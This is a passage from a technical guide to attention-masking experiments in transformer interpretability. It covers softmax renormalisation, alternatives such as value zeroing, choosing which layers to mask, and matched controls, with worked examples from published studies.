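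Errors are common at the boundary between the phases. The last position of the prompt already predicts the first token of the answer, so a mask that starts with the first generated token cannot affect that token, and it tests nothing if the answer is a single letter. Osaka and colleagues avoid this by counting the tokens that open the model's turn as belonging to the answer side. The opposite error can occur in software that recomputes the full sequence for every new token. If the experimenter switches on a mask for all query positions halfway through an answer, the mask also changes the states at earlier positions.

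### What the softmax does with the freed weight

Attention weights in a standard transformer sum to one, so masking an edge gives its weight to the others. Let $s_k$ be the score of key $k$ and $Z = \sum_m e^{s_m}$, so that $a_k = e^{s_k}/Z$. Masking key $j$ removes $e^{s_j}$ from the sum and leaves $Z - e^{s_j} = Z(1-a_j)$. Every other weight becomes

$$a_k' = \frac{e^{s_k}}{Z(1-a_j)} = \frac{a_k}{1-a_j}$$

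The remaining weights all grow by the same factor and keep their proportions. Let $o = \sum_k a_k v_k$ be the head's output before the matrix $W_O$. The new output is what remains of the old one without key $j$, scaled up:

$$o' = \frac{o - a_j v_j}{1-a_j}$$

Subtracting the old output gives the change:

$$o' - o = \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

The change in the head's output $o$ depends on how much weight the masked key had and how far its value $v_j$ was from $o$. If $v_j$ equals $o$, masking changes nothing, which is one way redundant values can hide an effect.

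Suppose a head gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three keys with values 10, 2 and 4. Its output is 6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 7. Masking the first key multiplies the other two weights by 1/0.4 = 2.5, giving 0.75 and 0.25, and the output becomes 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The formula gives the same change, 0.6/0.4 × (7 − 10) = −4.5. Masking the third key instead raises the output only to about 7.33.

Suppose instead that the first key has a weight of 0.98 and a value of 0, and that the others have weights of 0.015 and 0.005 and the same values as before. The head's output is 0.05. Masking the first key multiplies the remaining weights by 1/0.02 = 50, again to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output rises to 2.5. The head now writes fifty times as much into the residual stream, even though the masked key contributed nothing to the original output. Weights this high are common on attention sinks. The same mask can therefore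 barely change one head's output and replace nearly all of another's.

For a set of masked keys, the same formula holds with $a_j$ replaced by their total weight and $v_j$ by their weighted average value. Wahba and colleagues use this to estimate the effect of a mask without running it. Let $G_j$ be the gradient of the word's score with respect to the weight on key $j$, and $\bar{G}$ the average gradient over all keys, weighted by attention. The estimated drop in the score from masking a set of keys $R$ is

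$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} a_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} a_j}$$

The denominator is the exact softmax correction. The approximation is to treat the score as a linear function of the head's output, which is least reliable when the mask removes most of the attention weight.

In some newer models, the softmax weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes two such designs, one of them in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. An extra term in the denominator works like a phantom key with a value of zero. If two real keys have weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and the phantom has 0.2, masking the first key raises the other two weights to 0.5, so half of the attention now adds nothing to the output. The formula for $o' - o$ still holds if the phantom counts as a key.

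### Alternatives to masking the score

Other interventions on attention leave different parts of the computation in place, and a drop in performance means something different for each.

| Intervention | What it changes | What it leaves in place | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the score before the softmax | The query no longer reads the key, and its other weights grow | The stored states and a proper average over the other keys | Position $i$ needs to read position $j$ |
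| Zero the weight after the softmax | One contribution, $a_j v_j$, disappears | All other contributions of the head | The model needs this contribution |
| Zero the value vector | The same contribution disappears for every query that uses the vector | Keys, queries and weights at that layer | The model needs what position $j$ contributes to its readers |
| Replace the value with one from another input | The content of the contribution | The weights | The model needs content specific to this input |
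| Use uniform or average weights | How the head distributes its attention | All the values | The model needs to choose what it reads for each input |
| Remove the head | Everything that the head writes | The other heads | The model needs this head |

Serrano and Smith zeroed a weight after the softmax and rescaled the rest, which is equivalent to masking the score. More generally, adding the logarithm of a gate to the score has the same effect as multiplying the weight by the gate and renormalising. *Mask2Cause* (2026), which describes a method for finding causal links in time series, uses this general version. In the example with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, masking the first score reduces the output from 7 to 2.5, whereas zeroing the first weight without rescaling reduces it to 1.

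For a single edge, zeroing the weight and zeroing the value give the same output, because $a_j v_j$ is zero in both cases. But overwriting the stored value vector also affects every other position that reads it and, in models whose heads share keys and values, every other head that shares it.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced the method under the name Value Zeroing. For positions $i$ and $j$, the method sets $v_j$ to zero in every head of one layer while that layer computes its output at $i$. The score is the cosine distance between this output and the original. The paper zeroes the value instead of deleting the token's input vector because deletion would also change the token's query and key, and with them the attention pattern under study. In one test, BERT had to fill the gap in sentences such as "Jeffrey has not passed [blank] museums", where "museums" determines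 whether the answer is "these" or "this". Value Zeroing identified the decisive words better than the methods it was compared with, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. The score only measures a change in one layer's output, so to test necessity the experimenter has to leave the value at zero, run the model to the end and measure its performance.

The values determine whether zeroing or masking changes a head's output more. Let $A$ be the total weight of the masked keys, $\mu_m$ their average value and $\mu_r$ the average value of the remaining keys. Zeroing changes the output by $A\,\|\mu_m\|$ and masking by $A\,\|\mu_r - \mu_m\|$. Masking therefore changes the output less than zeroing when the remaining values resemble the masked ones, and more when the masked values are small. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) likewise reports that rescaling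 the weights after deleting tokens can reduce or increase the error.

An edit that changes a head's output less can change behaviour more. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) either masked the token that marks the beginning of the input to π0.5 or set its value to zero, and tested the robot policy on five simulated household tasks. Averaged over most queries, masking changed the attention output almost twice as much as zeroing did (5.67 against 2.96). But the median change in the robot's planned movements was 0.036 for masking and 0.238 for zeroing. Of 250 attempts, the unmodified policy succeeded in 107, the masked policy in 116, and the policy with the zeroed value in 140. Zeroing also improved success in a second run, but by a smaller 6 points. It is unclear why zeroing helped.

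Zheng and colleagues also replaced the token's value with one recorded in a different situation. This hardly changed the movements, and the policy again succeeded 107 times. The value is therefore nearly constant, like the activations in Yavuz's test on capital cities, and setting it to zero is not the same as removing information about the scene. When a value has a large constant part, replacing it better tests whether the model needs the part that varies.

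Uniform and average patterns test whether a model needs to adapt its attention to each input, because the head still reads every position. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) replaced every attention pattern in BERT and similar models with its average over many texts and trained a classifier on the resulting activations. Performance fell by 8% on average. The choice of constant pattern mattered a lot. In one model, the score for recognising names was 0.92 originally, 0.89 with average patterns and 0.57 with all patterns set to zero. An average pattern preserves regular behaviour such as reading the previous word, so a small loss shows that the model doesn't need to adapt its attention to each input, but not that it can do without reading other words.

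A uniform pattern is more drastic, since it also makes the head attend to tokens it had mostly ignored. In π0.5, Zheng and colleagues made each action token spread its attention equally over all the action tokens, including itself, and the success rate on three tasks fell from 38.7% to 4%. When they instead used an average pattern that depended only on the distance between two tokens, the success rate was 42.7%. The uniform result alone would have suggested that the policy needs attention patterns fitted to each situation.

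Transformers can do some tasks even with uniform attention. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, imposed it on all heads of small transformers that had learned to recognise balanced strings of brackets. Accuracy on strings like those in the training data fell by only 0.6% on average. Heads with uniform attention can still count brackets, so this result is not evidence that the models did not use the brackets.

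*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) distinguishes two ways to remove an attention head. Full ablation sets the head's output to zero. In pattern-preserving ablation, the researcher runs the intact model and records all its attention weights, then removes the head in a second run that reuses those weights. Later layers therefore receive different values but cannot change where they attend. The two methods gave similar results in that study. A researcher can also reuse recorded weights when applying a mask, to find out whether later heads fail because they receive the wrong content or because they attend to the wrong place.

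Masking the score is usually the best first test of whether one position needs to read another, because the head still outputs an average of real values. If the masked keys hold most of a head's weight, the test is worth repeating with their values zeroed or replaced instead. If the effect then disappears, the increase in the other weights may have caused the original result.

### How much to mask at once

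Names often consist of several tokens. GPT-2 divides "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and masking one of these leaves the others accessible. Only the last token in the name can attend to all the others. Geva and colleagues converted the state at that token into a list of its 50 closest words and found that, in the upper layers, almost half were associated with the person or thing named. Testing a claim about this collected information requires masking the last token, while testing a claim about the name as a whole requires masking the full span.

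Information about one object in an image may be spread over many tokens, including some outside the object's outline. Masking all image tokens, as Osaka and colleagues did, blocks all direct attention to the image, but the result doesn't show which object or property the model needed. A large group of tokens also tends to hold more of the attention weight, so masking it increases the remaining weights more.

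A group can also contain tokens that the claim does not mention. In π0.5, the text consists of a beginning-of-sequence token, the instruction and a newline. Averaged over Shi and colleagues' four sets of tasks, blocking all of the text during generation lowered performance by about 14 percentage points, but blocking only the instruction lowered it by 1.3. Blocking the instruction alone therefore does not account for most of the loss, although a reader might assume that it does from a label such as "no text".

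In models that reason in writing before they answer, a sentence is a natural unit to mask. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, examined 20 solutions to mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, averaging 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they blocked all later tokens from attending to it in every head and layer. They then compared the model's predictions for each later token with and without the mask, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. To measure the masked sentence's effect on a later sentence, they averaged the logarithm of this divergence over the later sentence's tokens.

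One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first gives 20 and sets out to check it in sentence 12. It later calculates 19, identifies the conflict in sentences 43 and 44, and resolves it in sentence 66 by not counting leading zeros. Masking sentence 12 had especially large effects on sentences 43 and 66, as one would expect if the model refers back to its first answer in those sentences.

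Such a mask puts the model in a situation it never met in training, so Bogdan and colleagues compared the results with a method that leaves attention intact. They had the model rewrite its solution 100 times from a given sentence onwards, and measured how the probability of each later sentence changed when the given sentence had a different meaning. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because rewriting also changes all the text in between, but these correlations are too low to treat the mask as a substitute for rewriting.

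They describe the masking measure as aiming at direct effects between sentences, but it is direct only in that the written text stays the same. Masking sentence 12 for all later tokens also changes the states at sentences 13 to 42, and sentence 43 attends to those states. To test only the edges from sentence 43 to sentence 12, one would mask sentence 12 only for the tokens of sentence 43 and leave the stored keys and values of the sentences in between unchanged. Information from sentence 12 could then still reach sentence 43 through those sentences, so the narrower mask may well show a smaller effect.

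### Pseudocode

The following function replaces the attention computation at each layer. It works both for the pass over the prompt and for single new tokens.

```
attention(layer, q, k, v, q_pos, k_pos):
    # q: new positions only; k, v: stored and new positions
    scores  = q · transpose(k) / sqrt(d_k)      # [head, query, key]
    allowed = copy of the model's own mask for every head

    if layer in chosen_layers:
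        for h in chosen_heads:
            for (i, j) in chosen_edges:
                if i in q_pos and j in k_pos:
                    allowed[h, row of i, column of j] = False

    stop with an error if any row of allowed has no True entry
    scores[where allowed is False] = -infinity
    weights = softmax(scores, over keys)
    return weights · v                          # then apply W_O as usual
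```

The edges use positions in the full sequence, but `q` has only one row when the model generates its 200th token, so code that looks for row 200 will fail or mask the wrong edge. The new entries are added to the model's own mask because replacing it could let positions attend to later tokens. The code checks for empty rows because a standard softmax over a row containing only minus infinity divides zero by zero. The edit has to come before the softmax. A hook that sets weights to zero afterwards runs without an error but performs a different intervention.

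## Choosing which layers to mask

A pair of positions has an edge at every layer, and masking only the layer-20 edge tests a different claim from masking the edges at all layers. Most published experiments mask one of four ranges: a single layer, a window of neighbouring layers that slides through the model, every layer from a chosen one to the last (layer-from masking), or all layers. In the table, $i$ is the query position and $j$ is the key position.

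| Layers masked | If performance falls | If performance holds |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | $i$ needs to read $j$ at this layer, although it can read $j$ at all the others | $i$ can do without reading $j$ at this layer |
| A window of $k$ layers | $i$ needs to read $j$ somewhere in the window | $i$ can do without reading $j$ in the window |
| From layer $l$ to the last | What $i$ read from $j$ below layer $l$ is not enough | $i$ no longer needs to read $j$ from layer $l$ on |
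| All layers | $i$ needs to read $j$ directly at some layer | $i$ can do without reading $j$ directly, though a relay position may still pass the information on |

Masking every layer removes the most information, so it is a sensible first test. If it has no effect, there is usually no effect to localize with narrower masks. But it doesn't show which layers matter, and because it redistributes attention weight at every layer, it is also the most likely to disturb the model in ways unrelated to the missing information.

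### One layer, or several together

If a mask stops the last position from reading "Oslo" at layer 20, the last position can often read the same information at layer 21, because the residual stream at "Oslo" still holds it. If any one of layers 18 to 22 can supply Oslo's latitude, masking up to four of them changes nothing. If each layer instead supplies a fifth of the information, masking one lowers the model's margin a little but rarely changes its answer.

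Masking a window of neighbouring layers together gives lower resolution than masking one layer at a time. If the model needs only one read, at layer 20, a nine-layer window lowers performance when centred anywhere from layer 16 to layer 24, so the curve shows a dip nine layers wide for a read that happens at a single layer.

The width of the dip also depends on how the $s$ neighbouring layers involved combine. If any one of them is enough, only the $k - s + 1$ windows that cover all $s$ layers have an effect. If all of them are needed, every window that includes at least one of them has an effect, and there are $k + s - 1$ such windows. The table counts the window positions at which performance falls, assuming all-or-nothing effects.

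| What the model needs | Windows of nine | Windows of five | Single layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A read at one particular layer | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| A read at any one of five neighbouring layers | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| A read at every one of five neighbouring layers | 13 | 9 | 5 |

In a sweep that uses only nine-layer windows, the model that can read the information at any of five layers produces the narrowest dip, which can be mistaken for the most precise location. Repeating the sweep with a second window width reveals the mistake. Real curves slope instead of dropping straight down, so the counts are only a guide. A window centred near the first or last layer also covers fewer layers, so a weaker effect there may only reflect the smaller mask.

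### The original windowed experiment

Geva and colleagues introduced the sliding window to trace how language models recall facts. They drew their queries from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, and kept a random sample that each model completed correctly. This gave 1,209 queries for GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and 1,199 for GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion. The window covered nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of the depth in both. At every position of the window, they stopped the last token from attending to the subject's tokens, to the remaining tokens or to itself. They then recorded the relative change in the probability of the token that the intact model had predicted:

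$$\frac{p_{\text{masked}} - p_{\text{intact}}}{p_{\text{intact}}}$$

On this scale, a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 counts as a drop of 60%.

The drop of up to 60% from masking the subject came in the middle and upper layers. The drop of 35 to 45% from masking the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), came at earlier layers. So the last position seems to collect the relation first and then the subject. Unlike a mask over all layers, each full window left the subject readable at 39 of GPT-2's 48 layers, so a large drop means that reading the subject earlier or later cannot make up for the loss.

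Word order might have produced this sequence, since many of the queries begin with the subject. Geva and colleagues therefore separated these queries from the rest, and found that subject information reached the last position in the same range of layers in both groups. They also found that the first token of the input matters whatever it is. When they left the first position readable, masking the subject lowered the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of masking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The effects of masking the subject and the relation still peaked at different layers. The experiment is thus better evidence of where the model reads the subject than of how much the model depends on it.

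A further test in GPT-2 masked every subject token except one to narrow down which positions mattered. The probability typically fell by 50 to 100% if the last subject token was masked, and usually stayed the same if it was the one left unmasked. This fits the earlier observation that only the last token of a name can attend to all the others.

In an appendix, Geva and colleagues repeated the sweep with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. At nearly every width, the relation mattered in early layers and the subject in upper ones. The exception was masking the relation in a single layer of GPT-2, which caused no significant change at any depth. Masking only single layers would therefore have missed this dependence, even though nine-layer windows reduced the probability by at least 35%. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers, which would fit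 either redundant reads or many small contributions. The drops also grew with the width of the window, but this is harder to interpret because a 21-layer window masks 44% of GPT-2's layers and leaves the last position much less context of any kind.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, encountered the same trade-off in Mamba, which has no standard attention but whose computation can be written as a similar matrix of weights between positions. Masking nine-layer windows appeared to impair the smallest models much more than the larger ones. But nine layers made up 37.5% of a small model, and with narrower windows the small models behaved more like the large ones. The apparent difference was therefore at least partly due to masking a larger share of the small models' layers. Comparisons across models should scale the window with model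 depth.

Endy and colleagues plot each result at the first layer of the window, whereas Geva and colleagues plot it at the middle layer. The same nine-layer window therefore appears four layers earlier on the horizontal axis in Endy and colleagues' newer paper.

### Masking from a layer to the end

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) tested at what depth a model stops needing the worked examples in its prompt. They used translation between English and French, because output in the wrong language clearly shows that the model has not picked up the task. The models were GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters, 32 layers), BLOOM (3 billion parameters, 30 layers), and LLaMA 7B and its chat version (32 layers each). The prompts contained five translated sentences, labelled only "Q:" and "A:" so that the labels did not give the task away. Sia and colleagues blocked all attention to these examples from layer $l$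 to the last layer, moved $l$ up one layer at a time, and scored the translations in BLEU.

When the mask began in the first few layers, the BLEU score was close to zero. It rose steeply as the starting point moved through the middle layers, with jumps of more than 20 points, and levelled off well before the last layer. LLaMA 7B came very close to its best score once the mask began at layer 14 of 32. The plateau started at about layer 25 in GPT-Neo and between layers 15 and 20 in BLOOM. For both LLaMA models, scores levelled off earlier when translating into English, their dominant training language (around layer 14), than into French (around layer 18).

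The number of examples had little effect on where the plateau began in GPT-Neo and BLOOM. But when a written instruction was left unmasked, these models reached their normal score with the mask starting at an earlier layer. The plateau layer therefore depends on the prompt and mask, not just the model.

The curves might also have plateaued because the models needed no attention to any of the input beyond that depth, in which case the plateau would not be specific to the examples. To test this, Sia and colleagues masked all the input from layer $l$ onwards, including the sentence to translate, so that the model could attend only to its own output. In English-to-French translation, every model then needed attention to the input until a much later layer, and GPT-Neo and LLaMA never came close to their unmasked scores. The models therefore still needed attention to the source sentence after they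 no longer needed it to the examples.

Osaka and colleagues used the same kind of mask to find that a 64-layer vision-language model needed access to the image until about layer 44.

### Necessary later, sufficient earlier

A layer-from curve is easy to misread as a map of where the model reads something. Let $P_{\geq l}$ be performance with the edges masked from layer $l$ to the last. Then $P_{\geq 1}$ is performance with the edges masked everywhere, and $P(\varnothing)$ is still that of the intact model. The share of the loss that the model recovers when it can use the edges below layer $l$ is

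$$R(l) = \frac{P_{\geq l} - P_{\geq 1}}{P(\varnothing) - P_{\geq 1}}$$

Suppose a model scores 30 BLEU with no masking, 2 with its examples masked at all layers, and 29 with them masked from layer 14 on. Then $R(14) = 27/28$, or about 96%.

This is a restoration test. The run with all layers masked is the spoiled run, and opening layers 1 to 13 restores performance. A high $R(l)$ shows that what the other positions have copied from the examples below layer $l$ is sufficient, provided the model can still use everything else, such as the source sentence. Access to the examples from layer $l$ onwards is then unnecessary. But the curve does not show that early access is necessary, since the model might do equally well if it first read the examples at layer 20. Testing that requires masking the early layers and leaving the late ones open.

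The same distinction explains why the curve can rise steeply at a layer where a single-layer test shows no drop. The rise at layer $l$ is $P_{\geq l+1} - P_{\geq l}$, the gain from reading at layer $l$ when all later layers are masked. A single-layer mask measures the loss from skipping layer $l$ while the model can still read at later layers. If those layers offer the same information, the rise may be large even though masking layer $l$ alone has no effect.

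Something like this happened in GPT-Neo. Sia and colleagues also removed one attention layer at a time, which cuts off the source sentence as well as the examples. Removing a layer between about 10 and 15 badly hurt the score, but removing any single layer from 15 on left it close to normal. Yet when they masked the examples from a given layer to the end, the score did not level off until that starting layer was about 25. The model apparently still gained something from the examples between layers 15 and 25, but did not depend on any one layer to get it. In BLOOM, the order was reversed. It could do without the examples from somewhere between layers 15 and 20, but it tolerated the removal of a single attention layer only from layer 26 on, presumably because it still needed attention for the sentence it was translating.

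### Erasing directions in a model that navigates

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) similarly swept through the layers to study a spatial representation. They trained a small 12-layer GPT-2 on random walks through a four-by-four grid. Each walk was written as a series of two-letter place names, with a compass direction between each name and the next. The places had new names in every walk, so the model had to work out the layout from the directions. In the test, the walk went round a loop, and the model had to name the final place, which was also the starting point.

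Baumgartner and colleagues chose a layer and, at its input, set the residual stream to zero at every direction token except the latest. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% when they did it at layer 8 or later. For two-step loops, which go to a place and straight back, accuracy was 65% at layer 1 and 100% at layer 2. Several heads in layer 1 attend to the place before last, which is the only information required to reverse the previous move.

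By layer 8, the model had copied what it needed from the past directions to other positions. A linear probe for a place's coordinates also reached its best score at that layer, explaining about 93% of the variance. Both results are consistent with the model converting directions into a map, but the sweep can't confirm this, because accuracy would recover the same way if the copied information were a running total of the moves or just the name of the correct place.

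Erasing a state also differs from masking attention to it, because other tokens still attend to its position and receive whatever a zero vector produces. That position can also take in new information by attending to its neighbours at later layers. An attention mask that stopped all other positions from attending to the past directions from layer 8 on would block both routes and be a useful check on the result.

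Two other models, trained to find the shortest path between two places, recovered only gradually as the erasure moved to later layers. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models keep relying on the directions and never form a self-sufficient map. This is plausible, but the first model had to complete a loop, while the shortest-path models had to write out a whole route, with a chance of error at each step. Giving all three models the same one-step question would separate the effect of training from the effect of the task.

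### The same methods on newer models

The layer numbers found in GPT-2 (2019), GPT-J (2021) and the first LLaMA (2023) are now mainly of historical interest, but both methods have also worked on later open models. Endy and colleagues repeated the windowed experiment on three versions of Llama 3 and two of Mistral. In all five, the last position had to attend to the subject in the later middle layers, as in GPT-2. Nearly all also depended strongly on the first token, most of all in the final layers.

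*From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) used both window and layer-from masks on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni as it answered multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. The model has 36 layers, and the window covered seven. Information moved from the video and audio to the question's tokens in the middle layers, then from the question to the last position in the late layers. Blocking the last position from attending directly to the video or audio had little effect at any depth.

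Masking the video for the last position in layers 31 to 35 (counting from zero) left accuracy unchanged at 42.24%, even though that position attended heavily to the video from layer 31 on. Most of that attention went to a few tokens that behave like attention sinks. When the researchers stopped all text tokens from attending to video and audio in these layers, accuracy was 42.52%. The masking had little effect because, as the window experiment showed, the question tokens had already received the relevant information in much earlier layers.

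They then used this result to save computation by deleting tokens partway through the model. With video and audio deleted after layer 26 and most of the question after layer 29, accuracy went from 50.25% to 49.75% on speech recognition and from 46.58% to 46.59% on visual recognition. Deleting a token is a strict form of layer-from masking, because no position can attend to it afterwards. Another task, counting speakers' utterances, is little use as a test because the intact model scored 26.39%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

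*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) blocks all attention, including attention to the numbers themselves. While Llama-3 added three-digit numbers, the experimenters set the output of every attention block to zero from a chosen layer up to layer 32. On sums that the intact model got right, accuracy collapsed if they started at layer 16 or below and was essentially unchanged if they started at layer 17 or above. GPT-Neo and LLaMA failed the same test in translation. Llama-3 probably passed because the answer to each sum was a single token, so the last position needed no further attention once it had information about both numbers. A translation has many tokens, and the model has to attend to the source sentence for each.

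Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, applied Sia and colleagues' mask to 15 two-step tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each task had 500 prompts, with five examples per prompt. In one task, the examples show how to replace a word with its opposite and capitalize the result, so "fast" should become "Slow". They scored the final answer and the result of each step alone, which for this task are "slow" and "Fast". As the mask started at later layers, the models first gave an intermediate answer such as "slow" and then switched to the final answer, "Slow". The curve for the intermediate answer falls as the curve for the final answer rises, so the two form an X.

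In the lower layers, the model thus reads enough from the examples to produce an opposite, but it needs further access to them to pick up the capital letter. A score for the final answer alone would have shown only one rise, so it is useful to record what the model answers under the mask as well as whether it is right. Yang and colleagues note that they chose tasks with clearly different steps, which makes the X easier to see.

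They found a less clear pattern with realistic instructions. They used 69 prompts with several requirements each, masked only the requirements in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and had another model grade the responses. The score for following a required format, such as JSON, rose sharply as the start of the mask moved from layer 17 to 20. Scores for tone and for including required content improved gradually, with no clear layer after which the model no longer needed to attend to the requirements.

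There is no standard window width. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) uses three layers by default and reports that wider windows slightly changed the size of the effects in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but not the conclusions. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) uses a five-layer window for image-to-text attention. The seven-layer window in Qwen2.5-Omni covers about a fifth of the model's layers, the same share as in the original experiment. Such repeats of the experiment cover open models, most with fewer than ten billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues leave unresolved whether their results extend to much larger ones.

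### Different ranges on one model

Shi and colleagues compared layer ranges in the robot policies π0.5 and OpenVLA by masking all layers, single layers, and windows of three, five and seven layers. They proposed that if masking all layers severely hurts performance but masking any one window has only a mild effect, the model probably spreads the pathway over many layers. If masking a narrow window causes a large drop in performance, the layers in that window are a candidate bottleneck.

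Without masking, π0.5 succeeded 93.5% of the time on a set of long tasks with two goals each. Success fell to 0% when its action tokens could not read the image at any layer, and to 4% when they were blocked only at the most vulnerable depth. This counts as a bottleneck under the rule. The result resembles that of the robot policy in *EWAM*, which failed when it lost access to video in the middle ten layers but not in the first ten.

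For text, by contrast, success fell to 39% when the action tokens could not read any text at any layer, but stayed near normal wherever Shi and colleagues placed a local mask. Here too, the instruction accounted for little of the loss. Masking it alone at all layers lowered success by 7.5 points, while masking only the beginning-of-sequence token and the newline lowered it by 36. The rule would imply that π0.5 reads its instructions over many layers, but a loss that appears only when all layers are masked can also come from small disturbances that add up from layer to layer. Before concluding that a model spreads information over many layers, it is worth repeating the all-layer mask on only the tokens that carry the information.

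In OpenVLA, masks at several depths each reduced success to zero. Shi and colleagues also describe this as a broad distribution of information, although their rule covers nearly the opposite case, in which every local mask has a mild effect. Mild effects mean that the layers can replace one another. When many local masks each reduce success to zero, either the model needs several of the masked layers or the masks damage it in some other way. Because "distributed" can describe both results, researchers should specify which one they found.

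### A procedure for choosing layers

The following order works for most questions about a fixed set of edges. The numbers are for a 32-layer model.

1. Mask all layers. If performance falls, continue. If it does not, check the code and the choice of positions before trying narrower ranges.
2. Slide a coarse window through the model. Eight layers with a step of four takes seven runs and covers every layer.
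3. Where a coarse window has an effect, repeat with windows of three or four layers and a step of one, then with single layers. Extend this a few layers beyond the region on both sides.
4. Run the layer-from sweep over all 32 starting layers. A search that halves the range each time would be quicker, but it assumes that performance only improves as the mask starts later, which it may not.

This takes about 60 runs over the data, depending on how many regions need a closer look, while testing every unbroken range of layers would take 528. These runs should all use the same inputs and the same measures, preferably both accuracy and the probability of the answer. The final test of the chosen layers should use inputs that weren't used to choose them. Matched controls should be applied in the same layers as the mask, as in *Deneb-Vritra*, which uses four-layer windows with a step of two.

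It also helps to write down how layers are numbered, because some code counts from zero and some from one. In Geva and colleagues' notation, blocking a connection between states at layer $l$ changes the attention block of layer $l + 1$, which reads those states. An error of one layer makes little difference to an eight-layer window but can ruin a single-layer test.

When the curves disagree, the combination is often more informative than any of them alone. The table shows what to expect in simple cases.

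| What the model needs | Single layers | Windows of five | Layer-from masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A read at layer 16 | Drop at 16 | Drop with the centre at 14 to 18 | Full performance if the mask starts at 17 or later |
| A read at either 10 or 20 | No effect | No effect | Full performance if the mask starts at 11 or later |
| Reads at both 10 and 20 | Drops at 10 and at 20 | Drops with the centre at 8 to 12 and at 18 to 22 | Full performance if the mask starts at 21 or later |

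Masking all layers makes the model fail in each of these cases. In the second row, the layer-from curve suggests that the model reads at layer 10, but it would do just as well reading at layer 20. Masking every layer from the first up to a chosen one reveals this other option, because performance falls only when the mask reaches layer 20. Masking only layers 10 and 20 confirms that these two are the alternatives.

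Sometimes a smaller mask does more damage than a larger one that contains it. Suppose a model's margin for the correct answer is 2. Reading a name at layer 22 adds 3 to the margin, and reading it again at layer 26 subtracts 3. Masking the window from layer 20 to 24 removes only the helpful read and lowers the margin to −1, so the answer becomes wrong. Masking every layer from 20 on removes both reads and leaves the margin at 2, so the layer-from curve shows no drop.

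Late attention sometimes harms an answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) removes attention cumulatively up to the last layer to look for heads that take a shortcut and spoil the model's handling of "not". The authors chose this range partly to match another method, which reads a prediction directly from an intermediate layer, and they accept that a window might have recovered more accuracy. If a window and a layer-from mask conflict in this way, the next step is to mask the later layers alone. A rise in performance would suggest that attention in those layers was harming the answer. If performance doesn't rise, the window itself may have disturbed the model, and the drop in performance under the window is weak evidence that the model needs the information at that depth.

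## Controls, measures and checks of the code

A sweep over many layers will usually find at least one window where masking lowers performance. Before treating that drop as evidence, the experimenter has to show that a comparable mask on other edges would not have caused it. The experimenter should also confirm that the result holds on inputs not used to find it, that the measure can detect a change, and that the code masked the intended edges.

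### What each control rules out

A matched control applies a mask of the same size and kind to edges that should not matter if the hypothesis is right. "Size" can mean the number of edges, the length of the span or the amount of attention the mask blocks, so one control is rarely enough.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges in the same layers | Any mask in these layers does this much damage | Most random edges carry little attention |
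| Edges of another kind in the same layers | The query position fails whenever it loses part of its input at this depth | The other edges may matter to the task too |
| A span of equal length | Losing this many keys causes the drop, whatever they hold | The spans may receive different amounts of attention |
| Edges with equal attention weight | Moving this much weight to other keys causes the drop | Such edges can be hard to find |
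| The same mask on an unrelated task | The mask damages the model in general | The model may already fail the task, or not use these positions for it |

Random edges are a common control but often a weak one because, as shown earlier, the effect of masking a key on a head's output depends on the key's attention weight. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026), for instance, used random edges as the control for an edge that carried about 98% or more of a head's attention. Any other edge from the same position carries at most about 2%, so if the two values differ equally from the others, masking it changes the head's output at most about 1/49 as much. Good performance after masking such an edge shows only that the model can tolerate a very small change to the head's output.

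A better control masks other keys with the same total attention weight, matched separately for each input and layer. If the tested keys hold 30% of the attention, the control masks other keys that also total 30%. If the tested keys hold more than half, the other keys in the same row of weights can't match them. The control then has to come from another query position or head that attends just as strongly to something irrelevant. Otherwise, the experimenter can leave the connection unmasked and replace the value it carries.

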